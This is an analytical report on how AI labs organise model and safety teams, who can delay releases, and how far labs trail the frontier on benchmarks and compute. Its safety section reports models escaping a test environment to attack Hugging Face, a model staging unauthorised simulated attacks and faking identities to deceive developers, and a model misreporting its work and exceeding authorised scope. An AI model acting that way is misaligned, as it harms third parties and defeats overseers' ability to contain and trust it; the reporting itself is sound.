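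It is harder to separate the effects of the new staff from those of the new structure. In the same summer, Meta hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind and put them in a protected group with the authority to throw out old code. The hires might have achieved little inside the Llama organisation, where teams were already fighting over what to include. Reorganising Llama's existing engineers could not have given them experience of training reasoning models at OpenAI. The combination of both changes is probably the best explanation for Muse Spark, but Meta's history can't show how much either would have achieved alone.

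### Microsoft and Amazon

Microsoft and Amazon also own enormous numbers of chips and have reorganised their in-house model groups, but neither has led a major ranking of general models.

Microsoft put Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, in charge of a new AI division when it hired most of Inflection's staff in March 2024. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI limited how large a model it could train, so for more than a year Suleyman's team could not attempt a frontier training run, despite its experienced staff and Microsoft's money. The team's first large model, MAI-1-preview, came out in August 2025 after training on about 15,000 H100s, and ranked 13th on Chatbot Arena. A revised contract removed the limit that October, and Suleyman set up a superintelligence team the next month. In March 2026, Microsoft put another executive in charge of its Copilot assistant so that Suleyman could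 concentrate on models.

Amazon released its first Nova models in December 2024, shortly after hiring the leaders of Adept and of Covariant, a robotics start-up. A year later its chief executive, Andy Jassy, combined the Nova group with Amazon's chip-design teams and put Peter DeSantis, a long-serving infrastructure executive, in charge. Rohit Prasad, who had led work on the models, left. Pieter Abbeel, a co-founder of Covariant, took over research on frontier models.

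Microsoft and Amazon had less reason to hurry than Meta did. Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI, and Amazon owns part of Anthropic, so each can profit from frontier models that it didn't train. Amazon has also given Anthropic capacity on hundreds of thousands of chips that its own researchers might otherwise have used. But Google also owns part of Anthropic and supplies it with chips, and it has still spent heavily on getting Gemini back to the front.

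## Public records on safety teams: where they sit and what they can stop

The changes at Meta and Google were mostly about who builds the models. Every lab also has to decide where to put the people who check whether a model is dangerous, and whether to let them delay a release. They test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, train it to stay within its instructions, and monitor what it does inside the company. This work takes staff, chips and time that could go into a stronger model, so an entrant might hope to catch up faster by doing less of it.

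### Separate teams and embedded researchers

A lab can give safety researchers their own group, with its own managers and compute, or spread them through the teams that train the models.

Members of a separate group don't report to someone whose job is to ship the next model, so they have less to lose by recommending a delay. They can also work for years on problems that no current product has, such as how people could supervise a model that does the task better than they can. Lambert wanted long-term research outside the modelling team for much the same reason.

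A separate safety group may first see a problem when the model is nearly finished. It can object, but fixing the problem usually means changing the training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such changes, including better reward models (which score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning) and training that makes models more honest about their own actions. A safety researcher on the post-training team can argue for changes like these before a run begins. But that researcher's manager is probably also trying to raise the model's coding score, and the two aims can conflict.

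A lab can have separate safety teams for current and future AI. In early 2025, Google DeepMind was recruiting for one team that studied the risks of much more advanced AI and another that worked on the safety of current Gemini models.

### Superalignment's compute

OpenAI is the best-documented example, partly because several of its safety staff criticised the company when they left. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then.

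That was a share of a fixed amount, while OpenAI's total grew very quickly. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2023 give a rough size for the promise:

0.2 gigawatts / 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent ≈ 105,000 H100-equivalents

20% of 105,000 = 21,000

Two years later, 21,000 would have been 1.2% of OpenAI's estimated total. The promise may also have covered compute that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, so the real figure could have been several times higher.

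The team apparently didn't get even that. Fortune reported in 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the matter. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling for compute and that safety had lost out to "shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it, and moved the remaining members into other research groups. The company presented this as a way to integrate safety more deeply into its research.

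OpenAI's Superalignment team had its own leaders and a long-term goal, but it still had to ask other people for chips. A separate team like this is much less independent than its place on the organisation chart suggests.

OpenAI closed another group, AGI Readiness, that October. In early 2026 it broke up its mission alignment team and reassigned its seven employees, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. That team promoted the company's mission, so closing it probably had little effect on the testing of dangerous models.

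### The preparedness dispute

OpenAI's preparedness team tested whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. A few weeks earlier, OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

OpenAI denied the Financial Times report, which the newspaper did not withdraw. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) adds that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team, apparently the only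 change to it.

Constantin points out that nobody disputes that senior staff now handle each risk separately. The two accounts disagree over whether those people still form a team. This matters because some risks cut across subjects. For example, a model that is good at hacking and can work alone for long periods might get around the monitoring that OpenAI relies on to catch every other danger. Jain could still bring the specialists' findings together, but she was new to running the whole area, since Engadget lists the previous head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, among recent departures.

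### Who can delay a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on each model the framework covers and recommends whether to release it. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, makes the decision. OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms. The framework lets those leaders decide without the group's participation, so the group has no power to "filibuster".

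| Lab | Who reviews the evidence | Who decides | Who else has a role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | The board can reverse the decision |
| Anthropic (2024 policy) | Internal safety and technical staff | Chief executive and "responsible scaling officer" | The board and a trust that elects directors receive the decision |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | Depends on which council is responsible |

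Anthropic gave the job of responsible scaling officer to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and an author of the first scaling-law paper. He understands the models as well as anyone but has a large stake in releasing them. None of the three labs gives its safety researchers the final decision.

OpenAI's strictest rule covers "critical" capabilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. The company must halt development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached this level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI wrote stricter security requirements, decided for itself which work met them, and paused the work that didn't. Some Astra training continued.

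Staff can also stop training. When OpenAI's monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

These commitments depend partly on what competitors do. Axios reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause. Time magazine reports that the new policy calls for a delay only if Anthropic's leaders think the company is ahead in the race and the risk of catastrophe is significant. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer, including a new entrant, releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. To do so, it must confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the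 other developer.

Governments can intervene too. In June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). Around the same time, Anthropic withdrew two models after the government ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, according to Tech Brew.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

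OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether the model stayed within the scope users had authorised, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done.

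The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks. Persistence makes an agent more useful but also more likely to work around a restriction when it should stop. A safety team that only measured dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, would have missed this.

The predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was a low standard for comparison. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which the model, already on sale, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. These attacks included creating fake identities to deceive developers.

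OpenAI had easier ways to get publicity than this decision, though sceptics could still see it as publicity, particularly because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI also had its annual developer event that day, and some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic. Jackson notes that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

The check delayed OpenAI, but the company didn't have to repeat pretraining because it kept the same base model for later versions. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, roughly two to six weeks after GPT-6.1 would have.

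This is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a release at OpenAI, but weaker evidence that the safety team can. OpenAI hasn't published the advisory group's recommendation. Jain may have persuaded reluctant executives, or they may have agreed with her from the start. Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but objects to a private company making it, especially since Google, SpaceX and Meta have strong incentives to release quickly while they are behind.

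### Whether thin safety staffing saves time

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Their organisation, SaferAI, gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18% in an earlier round of ratings in July 2025. The scores measure companies' written commitments. DeepMind, for example, scored below Meta despite its long record of safety research.

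| Lab | Published framework | Known safety staffing |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Allows release if a model lies in fewer than half the cases on one honesty test and answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests (August 2025) | A small team, which at least three people left around the start of 2026 |
| Meta | Bars release of "high" risk models and halts development of "critical" ones (February 2025) | Broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023 and moved most members into product and infrastructure groups |
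| DeepSeek | Nothing comparable by the end of 2025 | V4's contributor list doesn't identify safety staff |

None of the three publishes a count of its safety researchers, so outsiders can't test whether labs with fewer of them catch up faster. OpenAI does say in *Managing frontier AI risk* that requiring stronger evidence slows its releases but gives it more confidence to proceed, as EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

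OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The pauses total about 25 days, though they covered different work. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. Monitoring also uses compute, about 20% as much as the inference being monitored. If generating attempts takes 80% of a reinforcement learning run's compute, monitoring adds about 16% to the run's total compute.

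A lab that skipped these safety steps could release its models some weeks earlier, which can change a ranking without changing what the lab can build. xAI released Grok 4 about six weeks before publishing its safety report. Grok 4 led the Artificial Analysis index for only about four weeks, so it would probably never have led if xAI had spent another month testing it.

The gain doesn't necessarily grow over time. Suppose a lab finishes a model every three months and checks each one for four weeks while it trains the next. Every release comes four weeks late, but the releases are still three months apart. Pausing training does more damage because each pause delays every later model.

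Cutting safety work can also cause delays later. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed failures to contain its own models, and moving its research to more secure systems delayed it further. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok after people used it to make sexualised images of real people, and regulators elsewhere opened investigations. Some safety work also improves the product, since few customers want a coding agent that misreports its work. An entrant may save time by skipping checks for dangers its models can't yet pose, but probably won't save much by neglecting honesty or containment.

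### Influence that outsiders can't see

Counting blocked releases is a poor way to measure a safety team's influence. A team may never block one because engineers fix the problems it raises during training, or because executives overrule it or its members have stopped objecting. Staff numbers and reporting lines could be identical in all these cases.

Even employees can find it hard to keep track of a lab's promises. "I could never really tell what we had promised," a former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete in 2025, adding that it was also unclear who was doing the work or whether OpenAI had kept its promises.

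Outsiders who work inside a lab may learn more than public records show. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot that the company began in November 2026 with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The pilot's rules cover discussions with employees, disputes and publication. The assessors could compare what safety staff recommended with what executives did, if OpenAI lets them see both.

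The White House said on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadlines are for carrying out voluntary commitments that the companies made in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to set up the teams and choose the auditors before they know what standards will apply.

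## Benchmark records: how many months labs trail the leader

Most labs trail the leader by several months, so a lab that skipped a month of safety tests would usually still be behind. Measuring that lag requires a score that can compare models released years apart. No single benchmark provides one, because every model from 2023 would have scored close to zero on a test hard enough to separate the models of 2026.

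### Turning test scores into months

Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The method assumes that each model has a single underlying capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability needed to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

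On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, for example, a model at 150 would score 50% and a model at 155 would score 73%. Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best predict the recorded results. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

A lab's lag then comes from comparing scores and release dates. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and it scored 152.7. These are some of the leading models in Epoch AI's records:

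| Model | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 October 2025 | 150.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 161.3 |

The frontier passed GLM-5.2's level on 18 November 2025, so Z.ai's lag on 16 June was 210 days, or about seven months.

Tiny differences in score can change the measured lag a lot. Meta's Muse Spark, released on 8 April 2026, scored 154.6, just below the 154.7 of GPT-5.2 Pro, released on 11 December 2025, which gives a lag of 118 days. But in a version of Epoch AI's data a few weeks older, Muse Spark had 155.1 and GPT-5.2 Pro had 154.2. The first model to match Muse Spark was then Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, and the lag was only 62 days. The scores changed because Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and results, which shifts old scores slightly each time.

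### How long the lab will need

An entrant's investors would probably rather know how long the lab will take to reach today's frontier. That is a forecast, and it can differ from the lag:

lag ≈ gap in points / frontier's recent speed

time needed ≈ gap in points / lab's future speed

Suppose a lab scores 8 points below the frontier. If the frontier has been gaining 2 points a month, it passed the lab's current score four months ago, so the lab's lag is four months. But if the lab gains only 1 point a month, it will need eight months to reach the frontier's current score. The lag and the catch-up time are equal when the lab and the frontier improve at the same steady rate. When progress speeds up, the frontier usually speeds up first, so a forecast based on the lab's own slower record is longer than the lag. The lab can beat that forecast if it copies whatever made the frontier faster.

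Epoch AI finds that the top ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated the lag both ways for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026. K3's preliminary ECI of 155.5 put it between two OpenAI models from February and March, a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April, scored about 161. Moonshot would reach that score on 23 December if it kept to its own trend.

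That would be about five months after K3's announcement. By then the frontier would have been at 161 for 8.6 months, so Moonshot's lag would have grown by more than three months even though the lab had kept to its trend. On the slower trend for Chinese models as a whole, the lag would reach 11 months.

### A year at the top, then seven weeks

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026. Their median lead lasted about seven weeks, and the longest, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

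The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* takes this as a sign of much fiercer competition. That is partly right, but labs also replace their own models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before o1 overtook it, and together they kept OpenAI in front for 194 days in a row. OpenAI led for another 161 days in 2025 with o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. In both periods, rivals took much longer than seven weeks to overtake OpenAI.

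Some changes at the top are also too small to mean much, because Epoch AI counts any increase in score. ProPakistani reported that in June 2026 Epoch AI listed Claude Fable 5 first with 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro second with 160. After a refit, GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead again by 0.3 points. Each model's uncertainty range is more than ten points wide.

### The saw-tooth

A lab's lag grows by one month every month until it releases a better model, and then the lag drops suddenly. A chart of the lag over time has a sawtooth shape.

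The table gives the range for eight labs from spring 2024 to early February 2026. It uses Epoch AI's scores but treats the frontier as a straight line rising 15 points a year, so one unusual release can't shift the result by months. A lab can be slightly ahead of this line.

| Lab | Smallest lag | Largest lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.6 months ahead (December 2024) | 5.7 months (September 2024) |
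| Google DeepMind | 0.6 months ahead (May 2024) | 7.2 months (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 months (July 2025) | 11.5 months (April 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 months (February 2025) | 7.1 months (February 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 months (January 2025) | 11.9 months (December 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 months (July 2025) | 10.0 months (April 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 months (July 2024) | 17.8 months (February 2026) |
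| Meta | 5.0 months (July 2024) | 19.5 months (February 2026) |

Anthropic's best and worst figures both fall in February 2025 because it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the 24th, when its previous best model was four months old. The index probably overstates xAI's largest lag by almost two months, since it dates Grok 3 from April 2025, when developers could use it, rather than from its launch that February.

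A new release doesn't always make up the lost time. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3 in January 2025, and its next version scored 141.7 in May, 4.2 months later. At 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, the change in DeepSeek's lag was:

4.2 − (2.4 / 1.25) ≈ 2.3 months

So DeepSeek was 1.8 months behind after the first release and 4.1 months behind after the second, although its model had improved.

Meta's lag fell the most. On 7 April 2026, its best model on the index was Llama 4 Maverick, which was weaker than o1-mini from September 2024, so Meta was almost 19 months behind. The next day, Muse Spark cut the lag to two or four months, depending on the version of the index. A lag measured on release day always shows a lab at its best, and most lags reported in the news are measured then.

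### Chinese and open-weight models

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3's arrival suggested America's supposed lead of six to 12 months had collapsed. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 in one popular ranking of text models, but the gap looks more durable over a longer period. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and never by less than four.

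Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the two groups aren't identical. Epoch AI calculated the open-weight lag for each day from January to late May 2026, and it averaged four months, or 8 ECI points. When Epoch AI launched the index, a model that scored 5 points higher could complete tasks roughly twice as long, measured by the time a person would need. If that still held, the leading models could complete tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight models could.

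The four-month figure depends on a lenient rule. To allow for noise, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on randomly redrawn sets of benchmark results. It counted an open-weight model as having matched an older closed model if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations, so a model could qualify even if it was probably weaker. Requiring the open model to score higher on the main index raises the average lag to six months.

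The choice of tests matters at least as much. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with American models on nine benchmarks. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index for GLM-5.2, and scaling01 used both indexes for K3.

| Model | Tests | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks chosen by CAISI | About 8 months |
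| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | ECI | 7 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

GLM-5.2's lag is half as long on the Artificial Analysis index as on the ECI, and K3's is less than a third as long. scaling01 points out that agentic work and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Chinese labs have concentrated on those skills. K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. A company buying a coding agent might reasonably prefer the Artificial Analysis figure, but the ECI is a better guide to whether a lab has caught up in general.

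### Cyber capability

Governments watch the lag in hacking ability closely because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The lag is roughly how long defenders have to prepare.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

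The longer test is closer to a real attack, but AISI treats it as weaker evidence because it has few simulations and they include no defenders. DeepSeek V4-Pro shows the same pattern more strongly. It was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but in the simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that wasn't at the frontier even when it was new.

Later results don't show the lag shrinking further. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a separate cyber index. Kimi K3 set a record for open-weight models but was far behind the American leaders, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. That result is less certain because CAISI based K3's overall cyber score on a single benchmark of 41 tasks that involve exploiting software flaws.

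### Does catch-up time halve?

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim that open-weight models catch up in half the time with each new era of language models. They define three eras, choose benchmarks suited to each, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the era's first closed model.

| Era | First closed model | Open-weight match | Time taken | Average days between frontier releases |
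|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | About 17 months from its March 2023 launch | 213 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | 120 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 |

The pattern rests on only three data points and depends on which models are compared. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and did better on SemiAnalysis' own tests. Open-weight models took six months to match GPT-5.2, which is less than a third shorter than the 8.5 months of the second era, the reasoning era. In the first era, DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o within about 7.5 months, which is also faster than in the second.

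On the ECI, the time taken to pass the same closed models hardly changed, rather than halving. The original R1 passed o1-preview after 4.3 months, and Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, and at four months in early 2026. The corresponding score gaps were 7 and 8 points, a difference too small to show that open-weight models were losing ground.

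SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI disagree partly because SemiAnalysis measures how long open-weight labs take to match a given advance, while Epoch AI measures how far they trail the current leader. Dividing each catch-up time in the table by the average interval between frontier releases gives about 2.4, 2.2 and 2.9 releases. So even if open-weight labs copy a given advance much sooner than before, the leaders still release about as many new models in the meantime. Faster copying would help an entrant whose customers need a certain level of quality, but not one that wants to lead.

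### Training for the test and holding models back

Developers can create practice tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark and train on them, which raises the score more than it improves the model. Epoch AI says open-weight models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, so its four-month figure is probably too low. CAISI found a longer lag for DeepSeek, which fits this, since two of CAISI's nine benchmarks used questions that developers couldn't have trained on. DeepSeek itself had put V4 three to six months behind. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on their tests, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better tools around it.

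A lab's choice of tests can make a model look better than it is, even if nobody trained the model for those tests. Moonshot published 35 results for K3, of which 24 were for vision or agentic work and none were for very long documents. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, but that is little evidence of how it performs on the skills Moonshot left out.

Public records also understate the lag because labs have models before they release them. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement and 15 weeks before the public could use Fable 5. If a leader holds each model for three months and an entrant releases its models immediately, a public lag of five months is really eight. OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, 218 days after it finished training the model, while Cloutier and colleagues estimate a delay of about 114 days between the end of Mythos's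 training and Fable 5's release. If those two cases are typical, public records understated the lag by more in 2023 than they do now, and entrants have caught up more than the records show.

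## Statistical studies: how much computing power and know-how each explain

A lab that is months behind its rivals might have too few chips or get less out of each one, and the length of the lag doesn't show which. Money can fix a chip shortage fairly directly, but getting more out of each chip takes better methods and people who know how to use them. Economists and AI researchers have tried to separate the two causes by comparing many models whose training compute they know or can estimate.

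### A regression on 809 models

In the largest of these studies, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and adjusted it for lucky guesses. They estimated training compute with the usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens, then fitted this equation:

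log-odds of score = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + company + model

The log-odds of a score is the natural logarithm of score / (1 − score). This scale suits exam results because a model that already scores 95% has little room to improve, however much compute its developer adds.

| Term | How the study measures it | What it is meant to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Estimated training FLOP | Gains from scale |
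| Period | Three periods of nine to twelve months | Progress that the whole field shares |
| Company | Ten large developers, and three groups of smaller ones | "Secret sauce", or know-how particular to one developer |
| Model | Whatever the other terms leave unexplained | Specialisation, luck and errors in the data |

A score of 50% has log-odds of zero. Ten times the compute raises log₁₀(compute) by one, so it adds 0.789:

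1 / (1 + e^(−0.789)) ≈ 0.69

The model would therefore score about 69%, and another tenfold increase would take it to 83%.

Mertens and colleagues used the equation to explain why the best score rose from 30.2% at the start of their data, by Meta's Llama 2 70B, to 84.6% at the end, by OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
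| Company know-how | +0.3 |
| Model effect | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

They estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 5,000 times as much compute to train, which alone would explain more than the whole improvement. The negative model effect means GPT-4.5 did worse than the equation would predict for an OpenAI model of its size. From this and similar calculations, they attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

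Across all 809 models, however, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores. Company effects explain 14%, and 47% is unexplained. This is compatible with the frontier result because the two models in that comparison have an unusually large gap in compute, so scale is bound to matter most. Among models of similar size, other factors matter more. At the end of the period, the smallest model from a large developer that could score 15% used a fiftieth as much compute as the smallest such model at the start.

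### What a lab with a tenth of the compute would need

Any of the other effects can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute:

compute factor = 10^(effect / 0.789)

The period effect for the last nine months is 0.692, which means that a developer in late 2024 could match an early-2023 model with 7.5 times less compute, using methods that everyone had. But the effect for the middle period was already 0.702, so shared progress seems to have stopped completely by the middle of 2024. That is hard to believe, and it suggests that the equation doesn't separate shared progress from the other terms very well.

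The same conversion gives each company's efficiency relative to small developers. The ranges below are based on the study's published standard errors, with the 0.789 treated as exact.

| Developer | Compute factor | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 61 | 37 to 99 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2 to 380 |
| Google | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| Meta | 5 | 1 to 23 |
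| DeepSeek | 2 | 0.6 to 8 |

A lab with a tenth of the leader's compute must be ten times as efficient to match it, which requires a combined company and model effect 0.789 higher than the leader's. If it were only as efficient as the leader, it would score 50% when the leader scored 69%. By the central estimates, even Microsoft was only about six times as efficient as OpenAI. The study's factor of about 60 compares Microsoft with small developers, which an entrant hardly needs to beat.

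The study included few models from xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, so its ranges for their efficiency are too wide to rank them. The ranges don't even rule out that OpenAI was less efficient than a typical small developer.

Compute efficiency varied more within companies than between most of them. Among the ten large developers, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th, after adjusting for company and period. An ordinary lab could therefore make up for a tenfold shortage of compute with one unusually efficient model, but it couldn't rely on doing so every time. Some of the 41-fold spread is probably error in the compute estimates.

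### Problems with the compute estimates

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the size of their main models, so the study uses estimates from a website, LifeArchitect.ai, for 16 of them. It puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. If GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.2, which is still most of the improvement.

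Mertens and colleagues also repeated the analysis without these 16 models. DeepSeek V3 then became the best model, and compute accounted for 1.5 of the gain in log-odds. V3's score of 73.2% is about 1.8 log-odds above Llama 2's, so compute again explains most of the gain. But the table for this check gives a total of 2.5, and its components add up to only 1.2, so at least one of its numbers must be wrong.

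There seems to be a more serious error in the figure for V3 itself. The study gives it 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the usual rule gives for all of the model's parameters:

6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵

But V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The study overstates V3's compute about 18-fold and makes DeepSeek look much less efficient than it was, so DeepSeek's low place in the table is only weak evidence that it lacked know-how.

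Many of the 809 models also share a base model, so they are not independent observations. Most come from a public leaderboard where people upload adapted versions of existing models, and 770 of the leaderboard entries trace back to 211 base models. A small developer that fine-tuned a Llama model gets credit for the compute Meta used and for much of Meta's skill.

The estimated effect of compute depends on which models the regression includes. For the 61 largest models from major developers, the coefficient on compute is 0.467 instead of 0.789, so ten times the compute would take a model from 50% to only 61%. With the lower coefficient, compute would account for about two-thirds of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. These larger models are more relevant to the frontier, but the estimate is less stable because there are only 61 of them.

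### What the equation counts as know-how

The study counts only the compute that trained each model. If a lab uses nine times as much compute on experiments and finds a recipe that is three times as efficient, the equation attributes the improvement to know-how, even though the lab needed chips to gain that know-how. Since final training runs use less than half of development compute, the study probably understates how much a lab's success depends on its total supply of chips.

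Training on a stronger model's outputs has a similar effect. Mertens and colleagues include such "teacher models" in company know-how and don't count the compute used to train the teacher. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on text generated by other models. Nvidia, whose factor is also about 60, made its small Minitron models by cutting down a larger model and training the smaller version to imitate the original. Any entrant with access to a good teacher can therefore gain some of this efficiency.

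The data also end just as the frontier was changing. Mertens and colleagues excluded reasoning models because they didn't know how much compute those models used while answering. When they added the ten excluded models, compute explained a smaller share of the progress at the frontier, though still the largest share.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, five months after the data end. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) scored GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65 on an early version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The frontier had been rising by about 0.55 a year on that scale, so the 0.56 gain was about a year's worth of progress, made with less training compute.

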